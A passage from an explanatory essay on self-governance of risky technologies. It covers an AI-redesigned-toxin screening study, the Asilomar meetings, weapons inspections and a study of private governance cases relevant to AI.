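The quality of the screening also matters. In October 2025 scientists led by Microsoft reported in Science that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they had privately told the software's makers and helped them improve it. The improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work as toxins.

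In this episode, as in the Pugwash model, experts from different organisations discussed a danger confidentially and changed what their employers did. But everyone involved already wanted the software to work, so the experts did not have to persuade anyone to give up a product. The companies could also fix the software without a treaty or a decision by a head of state.

### When restraint held

Cobb concludes from both Asilomar meetings that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, because large financial interests make it much harder to restrict afterwards. The 1975 meeting and, so far, the case of mirror life support his conclusion. In both cases, funders could also refuse to pay for the research.

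The other cases suggest that commercial stakes are only part of the explanation. There was hardly any market for germ weapons in 1972, yet the Soviet Union almost immediately broke its promise to give them up, because nobody could check. The chemical industry was already enormous when governments agreed to inspect it, and the inspections have worked fairly well. Commercial stakes seem to matter most when a limit would prevent companies from selling their main products, and less when companies can accept inspections and carry on with nearly all of their business.

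Enforcement made more difference than timing. Funders could enforce agreements when scientists depended on public grants, but they could not restrain a state that paid for its own secret laboratories. That required inspectors. Scientists had studied how to inspect for both chemical and biological weapons, but governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons and rejected them for biological ones.

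*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, identifies only six cases resembling AI development in which private actors governed a risky technology themselves. It finds that such efforts are more likely when the danger is obvious, the field is small, the government may step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them. Asilomar had most of these advantages, but six cases are too few to show which of them was essential.
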